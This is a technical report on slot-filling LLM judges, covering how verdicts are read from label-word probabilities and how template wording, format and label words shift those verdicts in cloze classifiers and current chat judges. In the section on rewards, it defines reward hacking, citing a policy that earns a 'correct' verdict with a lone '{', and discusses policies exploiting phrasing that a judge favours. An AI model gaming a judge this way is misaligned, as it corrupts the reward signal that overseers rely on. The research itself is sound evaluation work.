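# Slot-Filling Judges: Sensitivity to Templates and Label Words, and Whether Policies Can Exploit It

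## How a slot-filling judge turns a blank into a verdict

A slot-filling judge, or cloze judge, is a language model that grades a text by filling in a blank. The user puts the text into a fixed template with one blank and compares the probabilities the model gives a few chosen words, such as Yes and No, for that blank. If Yes is more probable than No, the text passes. Researchers use these judges to rate summaries and check answers to mathematics problems, and they also use the resulting probabilities to train other models.

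A slot-filling judge can go wrong in two ways. Its verdict may change when someone rewords the fixed text or picks different answer words, even if the judged text stays the same. And a model trained to get good verdicts may learn to write texts that pass without deserving to. The first weakness doesn't prove the second, because the person running the judge chooses the wording and the answer words, while the model in training controls only the judged text. A judge could have either weakness alone, so it takes evidence to show whether they occur together.

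### Template, slot, label words

Suppose someone asks a model how many minutes there are in three and a half hours, and it replies "210". To judge the reply, drop it into this wording:

> The question was: {question} The reply was: {response} Is the reply correct? \_\_\_\_

The *template* is the fixed wording, including the blank. The blank marks the *verdict slot*, the position where the verdict is read. Yes and No are the *label words*, and the *verbalizer* is the rule that matches accept with Yes and reject with No. At the slot, the language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but the judge uses only the probabilities of the label words. Here 210 is correct, so a good judge gives Yes a higher probability than No.

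Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, defined this setup in a way that later work adopted. They wanted to classify texts from a handful of labelled examples. A *pattern* $P$ is a function that takes an input $\mathbf{x}$, which may consist of several pieces of text, and returns a text with exactly one blank. A *verbalizer* $v$ maps each label to one word in the model's vocabulary, and no two labels share a word. Together, $(P, v)$ form a *pattern-verbalizer pair*, and the predicted label is the one whose word is the most likely filler for the blank. This report calls a pattern a "template".

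Their example is deciding whether two sentences, "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie", agree or contradict each other. The pattern turns the pair into "Mia likes pie? \_\_\_\_, Mia hates pie." A reader of English would put No in the gap. But the paper's text assigns Yes to contradiction and No to agreement. This looks like a slip, since Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, pair contradiction with No for a template of the same shape. The definition permits either choice, because it requires only that the label words differ, not that they mean what the labels mean.

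A verdict can also have more than two options. For restaurant reviews, Schick and Schütze put the pattern "It was \_\_\_\_." before the review and used five label words, from "terrible" for one star to "great" for five.

These early systems ran on masked language models such as RoBERTa, which learn by restoring hidden words and can therefore read the text on both sides of a gap. A chat model writes from left to right, so its slot has to come at the end, where its reply begins. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) describes a current judge of this kind. The prompt supplies an article, a summary and a criterion such as fluency, and asks for a single digit from 1 to 5. Narayanan runs the model forward once and reads the probabilities of the five digits at the answer position, without generating a reply. The rating is the average of the digits, each weighted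 by its probability.

In both cases, the verdict comes from the probabilities the model gives to a few words at one position. A chat judge's template is longer than it seems, though, because the markers that open the model's turn also come before the slot.

### Option mass, renormalised score and verdict margin

A label word usually has more than one spelling in the vocabulary. "Yes", "yes" and "Yes" with a leading space can all be separate tokens, and all of them express acceptance. So let $A$ be the set of tokens that count as accepting and $R$ the set that count as rejecting, and let $p_t$ be the probability of token $t$ at the verdict slot. Add up each side:

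$$P_A = \sum_{t \in A} p_t, \qquad P_R = \sum_{t \in R} p_t .$$

Three quantities follow from these sums.

$$\text{option mass} = P_A + P_R$$

$$\text{renormalised score} = \frac{P_A}{P_A + P_R}$$

$$\text{verdict margin} = \log P_A - \log P_R$$

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) uses the renormalised score to rank a model's solutions to mathematics problems, so that the lowest-scoring ones can be sent to a human or recomputed. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments in language models, uses the margin, with "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes" on one side and their opposites on the other. When each side has a single token, the margin equals the difference between the two tokens' logits (raw scores). This is because a model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by a common total, which cancels when one log-probability is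 subtracted from the other.

For the earlier reply "210", if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.21 and "yes" 0.07, then $P_A = 0.28$. If No gets $P_R = 0.17$, the option mass is $0.28 + 0.17 = 0.45$ and the renormalised score is $0.28 / 0.45 = 0.62$. The margin, using natural logarithms, is $\log(0.28/0.17) = 0.50$, which is above zero, so the judge accepts the reply.

The renormalised score and the margin carry the same information, since the score is $1/(1 + e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$, but near the extremes a shift in the margin barely changes the score. If a new template raises the margin by 2, a judgment at $-1$ moves to $+1$, so its score rises from 0.27 to 0.73 and the verdict flips. A judgment at $-6$ moves to $-4$, so its score rises only from 0.002 to 0.018 and the verdict stays the same. A count of flipped verdicts therefore depends on both how far the wording moved the margin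 and how many cases were close to the threshold. *Rule vs. Consequence* prefers the margin because on 59 percent of its examples the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1, where real shifts barely change the probability.

Neither the score nor the margin reflects option mass. If both probabilities in the example were divided by ten, the score would still be 0.62 and the margin 0.50, but the label words would hold under 5 percent of the probability. Narayanan checked for this and found an option mass of at least 0.9997 on every item. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that option mass is much lower with other prompts, sometimes because the model is about to write something else entirely.

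The judge's designer chooses which tokens go into $A$ and $R$. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sums the variants with and without a leading space. In its example, an option whose two variants have probability 0.25 each beats an option with a single variant at 0.40, although a model that wrote out its most likely token would write the second option. A verbalizer can also list different words for one verdict and combine their scores, as the general formula in *Prototypical Verbalizer for Prompt-based Few-shot Tuning* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) allows. Gao and colleagues tried mapping each label to a set of words and saw no significant gain.

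### The margin is linear in one hidden state

By the time a language model reaches the verdict slot, it has condensed everything it will use there into one list of numbers, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at that position in the final layer. Each vocabulary token $t$ has a fixed list of the same length, its output vector $\mathbf{w}_t$. As Gao and colleagues write it for masked models, the token's logit is the dot product $\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{h}$: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. With one token per verdict, the margin is then

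$$m = \mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}} \cdot \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{No}} \cdot \mathbf{h} = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{No}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}.$$

So the judge measures how far the hidden state lies along a single direction, from No to Yes. Some models add a constant to each token's logit, which shifts the margin by a fixed amount. When Yes and No each have several surface forms, the formula is no longer exactly linear, but it comes close if one form dominates. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines chat judges that work the same way, with the verdict determined by the final layer's logits over the verdict words at the decision position.

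The template and response affect $m$ through the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, which is a highly non-linear function of both. The label words determine the direction along which $\mathbf{h}$ is measured. Replacing Yes and No with True and False changes this direction, and if the template also names the label words ("Answer Yes or No"), the hidden state changes too. *Sensitivity* is how much $m$ changes when the template or the direction changes and the response stays fixed. A policy in training can change $m$ only through its response, with everything else fixed. The formula does not imply that a judge whose $m$ is unstable under one of these kinds of change is also unstable under the other.

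The margin also measures $\mathbf{h}$ along only one direction. In RoBERTa-large, the model Gao and colleagues used, this reduces 1,024 entries to one number. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured what such a reduction can lose on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a set of paired answers built so that the better-looking answer is the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time, which is below chance. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activations reached 84.6 percent, or 68.6 percent after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. On these pairs, then, a judge could give a wrong verdict even when its activations contained the relevant information. Where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, reading the activations gave no advantage.

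### Probability, threshold, written word

A verdict can be read from the slot in several ways. A *continuous* reading keeps the renormalised score or the margin. A *thresholded* reading keeps only which side of the threshold that value falls on, accept or reject. In a *written* reading, the model writes its answer and a program searches the text for a verdict. For the reply "210", the continuous reading is 0.62 and the thresholded reading is "accept". The written reading depends on the 55 percent of the probability that lies outside the label words. If 0.30 of it is on the token "The", a model that always writes its most likely token will begin "The reply is…", and the verdict will depend on how the sentence ends and how the program parses it.

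Thresholding discards much of the information in the judge's score. Gulati and Wunder call the sampled verdict a "thresholded, one-bit degradation" of the score. They want to rank answers by risk, and a score with only two values leaves most answers tied. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the model's top choice with averaging the possible verdicts, weighted by their probabilities, across judges and settings. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

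Written verdicts are still common, partly because they let the judge reason first. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, uses two formats. For a "quick verdict", the judge is asked for one word and can write up to ten tokens. For a "reasoned verdict", it can write up to 8,192 tokens and ends with CORRECT or INCORRECT in a box.

When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the probability of the verdict token is less informative, because the reasoning has usually settled the matter. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found this with a fact-checking judge whose required output put a reasoning field before the verdict field. The paper set out to test whether "conflicting evidence" was a close runner-up when the judge picked a side. Over 279 responses, the probability of the emitted verdict had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. The judge had already stated its decision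 in the reasoning, so this probability didn't show how close the decision had been. The *Judgment Distribution* study points the same way. Among judges read by the average, those that skipped the reasoning were more accurate in 30 of 40 cases.

For a judge like the one in *Cherry-pick Override*, then, the margin is a poor measure of doubt, and the template and response affect the verdict through the reasoning they prompt, before the judge fills the blank. A change in wording can still flip the thresholded verdict, and a policy can still exploit it. Evidence from reasoning judges is therefore relevant to both sensitivity to wording and exploitability, but not to how far a margin moved.

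### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model, called the *policy*, learns from scores on its own attempts. The policy responds to a prompt, something else assigns the response a number, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded responses more likely. This cycle then repeats. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides a typical current example. At each of 300 steps, a policy with 1.5 billion parameters answers 32 mathematics problems eight times each, and a judge's verdict is the only reward. The algorithm, GRPO, scores each response relative to the other seven responses to the same problem.

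Judges are used when answers vary too much in form for a rule to check, or when quality is a matter of degree. The policy then learns whatever raises the judge's verdict. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure, for instance by sending a lone "{" that the judge marks as correct.

Researchers rewarded models through fill-in-the-blank questions before chat judges existed. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020), in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*, trained a summarizer this way. They took a human-written summary of each article and cut words out of its sentences. "Federal Reserve increases interest rates" became "\_\_\_\_ increases \_\_\_\_", with four candidate fillings, one of which swapped the Federal Reserve and the interest rates. A separate question-answering model then read the policy's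 summary and picked a filling. The reward was the average probability it gave to the correct fillings, on the reasoning that a summary with the right facts makes the questions easy. The total reward included this cloze reward, with a weight of 0.05, alongside ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the human summary.

On New York Times articles, adding the cloze reward to the better of Huang and colleagues' two systems raised ROUGE-1, the overlap in single words, from 50.47 to 51.29. But when they compared cloze scores with errors that human readers had marked, summaries with more invented content tended to score slightly higher, so the reward did not penalise invention. They suspected this was because the questions came from human summaries, which also add outside knowledge.

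Their scorer was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on more than a million questions, with an added layer that chose among the four candidates. It never read label words from a vocabulary, so it was not a slot-filling judge in the strict sense. As with later judges, though, the policy wrote the text that the scorer read but could not control the blanks or the options.

Current systems read the reward directly from the probabilities a general model gives to tokens. *Uniworld-V2* (2025), which trains image-editing models, asks a model that takes images and text to score an edit, then averages the digits 0 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. It also tested the plain version, which uses the probability of Yes relative to No. *TOPReward* (2026) shows a model a video of a robot at work, states that the robot completes a given task, asks whether the statement is true, and uses the log probability of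 the token "True" as the reward.

Unlike the renormalised score, that last choice also depends on the option mass. The log of an accepting word's raw probability is the log of its renormalised score plus the log of the option mass. For the reply "210", $\log 0.28 = \log 0.62 + \log 0.45$. During training, a response can therefore earn more by making the judge more likely to answer with one of the label words, even if the renormalised score stays the same.

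*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared several such forms directly, using GRPO to train on a teacher model's judgment expressed as a probability, a log probability, a logit difference or a binary verdict. The log probability gave the largest gains in accuracy, 21.0 percentage points on grade-school mathematics and 5.7 on coding, against 17.7 and 0.3 for the plain probability. The binary verdict gave the smallest average gain. The ranking is tentative, since it rests on one training run per form and about 300 test items in each domain. A plausible reason for it is that raising the score from 0.55 to 0.60 doesn't increase a binary reward, while a continuous reward rises with every small increase in the score, including increases that come from phrasing the judge happens to favour.

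## How template wording moved few-shot cloze classifiers

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers measured how much the template matters when a model that has seen only a few labelled examples classifies texts by filling in a blank. The models are old and mostly small by current standards, but every text had a known label, and the researchers could change the wording around the label words while keeping those words fixed.

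Most of these studies *fine-tuned* the model. They put each labelled example into the template and adjusted the model's weights until it filled the blank with the right label word. Others left the weights unchanged and either placed solved examples in the prompt (*in-context learning*) or gave no examples (*zero-shot* use).

### Punctuation, sentence order and the place of the blank

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They used 16 training examples of each class, and the label words were always Yes, Maybe and No. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy across five random samples of training examples.

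| Template | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| {first}? \_\_\_\_, {second} | 77.2 | 3.7 |
| {first}. \_\_\_\_, {second} | 76.2 | 3.3 |
| {first}? \_\_\_\_ {second} | 74.9 | 3.0 |
| {first} {second} \_\_\_\_ | 65.8 | 2.4 |
| {second}? \_\_\_\_, {first} | 62.9 | 4.1 |

Swapping the sentences lowered the score by 14.3 points, and moving the blank to the end lowered it by about 10. The two punctuation changes lowered it by 1.0 and 2.3 points, less than the standard deviation, so they could be noise. Even the worst template beat ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no template and trains a new output layer, by 14.5 points.

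Li, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Pre-trained Token-replaced Detection Model as Few-shot Learner*, ran similar tests on ELECTRA, a model trained to detect words that another model has swapped into a text. Because ELECTRA doesn't fill blanks, they wrote all the label words into the template, as in "It was great terrible", and chose the word that ELECTRA rated least likely to be a replacement. They compared ELECTRA with RoBERTa-base, which did fill a blank, and fine-tuned both on 16 examples per class.

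On MNLI, a task like SNLI, four templates with the same label words gave accuracies from 53.6 to 58.8 percent for ELECTRA and from 54.0 to 58.7 for RoBERTa. ELECTRA did worst without any punctuation, and RoBERTa did worst when the words "this is good" came before the second sentence. The best template had a question mark for ELECTRA and a full stop for RoBERTa, but those two templates differed by only about a point on either model, too little to establish a preference. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, moving the label words from the end ("It was great") to the front ("great:") lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 3.0 points and ELECTRA's by 0.3.

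In several of these comparisons, words or punctuation changed along with the position of the blank. *Do Prompt Positions Really Matter?* (Mao, Middleton and Niranjan, 2023) isolated the effect of position by keeping the words of an established template and only rearranging its pieces. It tested 14 arrangements for tasks with one text and 45 for tasks with two, again with RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class. The gap between the best and worst arrangement was 5.1 points on SST-2, a one-text task. Among the two-text tasks, it was 17.8 points on RTE, which asks whether one text implies another, and 14.8 on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The two-text gaps are larger partly because the best and worst of 45 arrangements will usually be further apart than the best and worst of 14.

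With 32 examples per class, the best BoolQ template was ungrammatical. It gave the passage, then "Question: ? Answer: .", then the blank, and finally the question. It beat the normal version by 3.8 points. Some of that lead is probably luck, since it was the best of 45 templates on the test data.

### Templates that give the wrong instruction

If a model uses its template as an instruction, a wrong instruction should lower its accuracy. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this on RTE with yes and no as the label words throughout. They wrote the templates before evaluating the models, always put the premise before the hypothesis, and aimed to match punctuation across template types. The table gives median accuracy, in percent, for three of their models. ALBERT is a masked model, and T0 is a model already tuned to follow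 instructions. Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned both on 32 examples and put 16 examples in GPT-3's prompt.

| Kind of template | Example | ALBERT | T0 (3B) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…" | 70.2 | 75.5 | 65.3 |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 72.9 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…" | 65.2 | 74.9 | 65.0 |
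| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" | 70.8 | 72.6 | 61.7 |
| No wording | premise and hypothesis only | 63.2 | 69.7 | below 50 |

ALBERT and T0 did as well with an irrelevant sentence about zoning as with a proper question. None of the eight models tested with examples did significantly better with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones. Six of the eight did better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but the kind varied by model. The GPT-3 result is weaker evidence. GPT-3 scored four points higher with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, but Webson and Pavlick could afford only one run per template, so a real difference might have gone undetected.

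ALBERT's results also varied more with instructive templates than with irrelevant ones, with interquartile ranges of 8.1 and 2.4 points respectively. The 8.1-point spread comes partly from the choice of training examples, but it is larger than the gap between the medians for the two kinds of template.

The effect of punctuation depended on the model and the type of template. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and followed it with a question mark. Without these marks, ALBERT and T0 did much worse on irrelevant templates, but their results on instructive templates hardly changed. For T5, which T0 was built from, removing the marks made no difference on irrelevant templates and improved accuracy on instructive ones at 32 and 64 examples.

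Instruction tuning only partly helped. With no examples, T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other kind. Yet it scored 78 percent both with "Are we justified in saying" and with a template asking whether the text was grammatically correct. RTE's sentences are all grammatical, so a model that followed the second template would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7 percent. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model applies the criterion in its template, which matters for any judge meant to follow a rubric.

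### Changes of format alone

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words and varied only the layout. A format fixes details such as whether a field begins "Passage:" or "PASSAGE :", and whether a space, a line break or a pair of bars separates it from the next. Each task used the same solved examples in the same order under every format. In the 19 multiple-choice tasks, a format could also change the numbering of the options, for instance from letters to Roman numerals, so the label words sometimes changed too.

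Their measure is the *spread*, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i \text{acc}(p_i) - \min_i \text{acc}(p_i),$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the formats tried. Over 53 tasks, with ten random formats each and one or five examples in the prompt, the median spread for models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families was 7.5 points. The largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. On a task with four types of stereotype to tell apart, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing among four options would score 25, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong answers.

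The spread depends on how many formats the experimenter tries. Going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least five points on about 17 percent of tasks. With 320 formats and one example, the median spread was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, though Sclar and colleagues had to score GPT-3.5 by its written answers because they could not see its full probabilities. Spreads from different papers are therefore hard to compare. For example, Gao and colleagues used five SNLI templates, while Mao and colleagues used up to 45.

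Measured sensitivity also depends on how the experimenter reads the answer. When Sclar and colleagues changed a single detail, such as one separator, accuracy moved by at least five points in 24 percent of cases if they matched the model's written answer, but in 11 percent if they compared the probabilities of the valid options, as a slot-filling judge does. A likely reason is that a written answer can also fail by not being one of the options.

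The researchers also could not find good formats through small changes. When they made two single changes in a row, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, which is what chance would give. A format that suited one model often failed to suit another, so comparisons between models also depended on the format. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, another format reversed the lead by at least two points 14 percent of the time.

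### Proposed causes

One explanation is that a good template makes the task resemble pretraining. Gao and colleagues point out that filling a blank, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, reuses the model's existing output vectors. Logan, Balažević and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea in *Cutting Down on Prompts and Parameters* by deleting the template, leaving only the input and the blank, and using random tokens as label words. Fine-tuned this way, RoBERTa still did significantly better than with a new output layer on three of eight tasks, and ALBERT on five. So part of the benefit comes from the blank itself, which explains why cloze classifiers learn quickly but not why one wording beats another.

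Familiar wording is a more specific explanation. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, measured familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

Gonen and colleagues expanded a small set of hand-written prompts by paraphrasing them with GPT-3 and by translating them into another language and back. Across a wide range of tasks, prompts with lower perplexity, whose wording was more predictable to the model, performed better. This is a correlation among reasonable prompts, and unusual wordings may also be less clear, so it doesn't prove that familiar wording itself improves performance. Mao and colleagues' scrambled BoolQ template doesn't fit the familiarity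 explanation well, although they had fine-tuned their model, and fine-tuning may make unfamiliar wording matter less. Familiarity also doesn't easily explain the weak agreement between models in Sclar and colleagues' results, unless the models were trained on different formats.

The evidence that the position of the blank matters is more direct. Mao and colleagues varied the position while keeping the words constant, and on RTE the best arrangements usually had the blank between the two texts. Webson and Pavlick found much the same with templates that had no wording. With the blank between premise and hypothesis, ALBERT learned nearly as fast after 32 examples as with the average instructive template, while some other arrangements did far worse. None of these experiments shows why the middle position works well, but it may be because "Yes," or "No," between two statements resembles ordinary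 dialogue. Chat judges can't have the slot between the texts, but the order of the texts before it can still vary.

Sclar and colleagues used a simple classifier to identify which of ten formats a prompt had used from the final hidden state, from which the model predicts its answer. The classifier was at least 98 percent accurate on all 31 tasks they analysed. Tasks whose formats were easier to distinguish also tended to have larger spreads, with a correlation of 0.42 for one example in the prompt and 0.56 for five. The format can therefore be identified from the state that determines the verdict, but this does not predict whether a given format will help or hurt.

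Webson and Pavlick suggest that features of the template interact with accidental features of the training examples, which would explain their puzzling results on punctuation. They did not test this idea.

### What fine-tuning changes

Schick and Schütze tested the same templates before and after fine-tuning RoBERTa-large on ten examples in total. They kept the label words fixed for each of the three tasks below: predicting a restaurant review's star rating (Yelp), a news story's section (AG's News) and a question's topic (Yahoo).

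| Task | Templates | Zero-shot: mean (standard deviation) | Zero-shot: best | Ten examples: worst | Ten examples: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4 | 33.8 (9.6) | 40.8 | 39.6 | 52.4 |
| AG's News | 6 | 69.5 (7.2) | 79.4 | 82.1 | 85.0 |
| Yahoo | 6 | 44.0 (9.1) | 56.4 | 50.2 | 63.6 |

The worst zero-shot template's score isn't reported, but the standard deviation gives a minimum for the gap between the best and worst templates. If the scores of $k$ templates have standard deviation $s$, the gap is at least $2s\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$. That is 16.6 points for Yelp, 13.1 for AG's News and 16.6 for Yahoo. After fine-tuning on ten examples, the gaps were 12.8, 2.9 and 13.4 points. Fine-tuning nearly removed the effect of the template on AG's News, but left much of it on the other two tasks.

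Logan and colleagues go further and argue that the template is extremely important only when the model is not fine-tuned. With 16 examples per class and the usual label words, they compared hand-written templates with no template. RoBERTa did better without a template on four of eight tasks. On the others, the loss from removing it could be large, at 14.2 points on RTE and 8.8 on SST-2. They also cite *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (2021), which found that different hand-written templates reach similar accuracy after fine-tuning. That study estimated that filling a blank, with the best template for each task, was worth hundreds of extra labelled examples on average compared with training a new output layer.

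More examples narrow the spread on some tasks but not others. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, going from 16 to 128 examples per class reduced the spread from 5.1 points to 1.7 on SST-2, but on RTE it went from 17.8 to 18.1. This need not conflict with the finding about hand-written templates, because their experiment included arrangements nobody would choose on purpose.

Examples in the prompt reduce sensitivity to template wording much less than fine-tuning does. With five solved examples instead of one, a quarter of tasks still had spreads of 31 points or more on LLaMA-2-70B. Without any examples, GPT-3 matched its published accuracy on RTE only when Webson and Pavlick used the exact published prompt, and it scored at chance with every other template they tried. A general chat model used as a judge without further training is closer to these cases than to a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

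### Equal accuracy, different answers

All of these figures compare average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose two templates for a yes-or-no task have accuracies $a$ and $b$, and both are right on a share $c$ of the items. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so the share of items on which they disagree is

$$d = a + b - 2c.$$

T0++ scored 78 percent with both the sensible question and the grammar question. If it got the same items wrong each time, then $c$, the share of items it got right with both templates, was 0.78, and the templates never disagreed. If it got no item wrong with both, then $c = 0.56$ and the templates disagreed on 44 percent of items, or about 120 of the 277 in RTE's validation set. The accuracies are consistent with either case, but for a judge, the second would mean that changing the template changes which responses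 pass.

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 cloze templates for 38 factual relations, with several paraphrases for each relation, and checked whether a model gave the same answer to all of a relation's paraphrases. Consistency was poor for every model they tested, though it varied widely between relations. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) measured consistency and accuracy in RoBERTa models that were pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion tokens and then fine-tuned identically. Both rose with each increase in pretraining data.

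## How much rewording moves the verdicts of current judges

The few-shot studies could score each template by its accuracy, but judges are usually used where no correct verdict has been recorded. Researchers therefore check whether a judge gives the same text the same verdict when the instruction is reworded, much as Elazar and colleagues checked factual answers. Chat judges complicate this check because their verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same.

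### Allowing for the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 chat models with pairs of instructions that ask for the same verdict in different words. One of their instructions for checking facts is:

> Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only. {text}

They pair it with this one:

> Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO. {text}

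The statement that replaces {text} is identical in both. *Paraphrase agreement* is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under both wordings. *Repeat agreement* is the share on which it gives the same verdict when it receives an identical prompt twice. The stability score is the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \text{paraphrase agreement} - \text{repeat agreement}.$$

A score of −0.05, or a loss of 0.05, means that rewording the instruction changes the verdict on 5 more items per 100 than repeating the same instruction does. The score doesn't take the correct answer into account, so a judge that gives the same wrong verdicts every time gets a perfect score of zero.

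Without the subtraction, random variation would count as sensitivity to wording. A chat model normally picks each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely token, but when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences between runs can still change which one is most likely. Almost all the judges in *JudgeSense* ran at temperature 0, and their repeat agreement still ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 across judges and tasks.

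The subtraction can mislead when a judge is noisy. Suppose a judge answers Yes to an item with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other. Its answers to the two wordings agree with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Two answers to the same wording agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ for the first wording and $q^2 + (1-q)^2$ for the second. Subtracting the average of those two from the agreement across wordings leaves

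$$-(p - q)^2.$$

If a judge without noise switches from Yes to No, its probability of Yes falls from 1 to 0 and the loss is 1. If a noisy judge's probability of Yes falls from 0.7 to 0.3, its usual verdict also switches, but the loss is only 0.16. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general form of this expression for any number of verdicts. They also point out that the expected score is below zero whenever the wording has any effect, so the size of the loss matters more than whether it differs from zero.

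Their coherence results, in which judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, show the problem in practice.

| Judge | Paraphrase agreement | Repeat agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.668 | 1.000 | −0.332 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, through an agent harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |

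Rewording changed DeepSeek's verdicts more often than Llama's. DeepSeek's loss, the drop from repeat agreement to paraphrase agreement, still looks much smaller because its verdicts also changed on a third of identical prompts. Haiku's loss shrank when the researchers ran it through an agent harness (software that wraps a model for multi-step work), which sent the items in batches of 50 and gave no control over temperature. Haiku became less consistent in every way, but its repeat agreement fell further than its paraphrase agreement.

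Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret any result with repeat agreement below 0.90. They adopted this cut-off after a pilot in which a wrong setting lowered repeat agreement to 0.864 and hid the whole effect. The cut-off excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. It raises the average loss on coherence from 0.158 to 0.181 but changes the averages for the other tasks by at most 0.005.

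Formatting can also distort the score, because a reply the parser can't read counts as a disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.158 when choosing the more relevant of two passages, but 33 percent of its replies were unreadable on one side of the comparison and 12 percent on the other, so much of the loss comes from unreadable replies. Its repeat agreement on this task was 0.789, so this result is among those excluded.

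### Losses by task and by judge

*JudgeSense* has 880 human-labelled items from existing datasets. Judges mark 250 statements as correct or not, rate 250 summaries for coherence, pick the more relevant passage in 250 pairs drawn from 50 search topics, and pick the better response in 130 pairs drawn from 68 questions. Each task has five prompt wordings, and each item appears under two of them. The judges ran without reasoning where the provider allowed it and mostly answered with a single word, digit or letter. At temperature 0, such an answer is close to a thresholded reading of the verdict slot.

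| Task | Possible verdicts | Judges counted | Average loss | Gap between most and least stable judge | Loss reliably above 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 19 | 0.181 | 0.270 | yes |
| Factuality | Yes or No | 24 | 0.057 | 0.128 | yes |
| Preference | A or B | 20 | 0.045 | 0.131 | no |
| Relevance | A or B | 24 | 0.034 | 0.122 | no |

The results in the last column depend on whether the researchers treat the judges as independent. Seven of the 25 judges come from one company, Alibaba. Models from the same company share training data and methods, so they probably react similarly to particular wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether the average loss exceeded 0.02, the smallest loss they considered meaningful. All four tasks passed when they treated the judges as independent. When they grouped the judges by the company that trained them, preference failed narrowly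 and relevance failed clearly.

Failing this test doesn't show that the loss is negligible, because on both of those tasks more than half of the individual results were too imprecise to detect an effect of the size they showed. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, since the researchers chose it after seeing the first judge's results. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

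Part of the large loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, where a small shift is more likely to change the verdict than on a two-point scale. Merging 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low" reduced the average loss from 0.181 to 0.074, still somewhat more than for factuality. Most changed ratings had moved by a single point. Judges were also poor at rating coherence. The best one matched the human rating on 45.2 percent of summaries, compared with 34.8 percent for always answering 4.

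The small losses on two-way choices are harder to interpret, because a thresholded verdict changes only when the judge's preference crosses the threshold. Judges may be steady when they compare two passages, or their preferences may shift without changing the verdict. *JudgeSense* records only written verdicts, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

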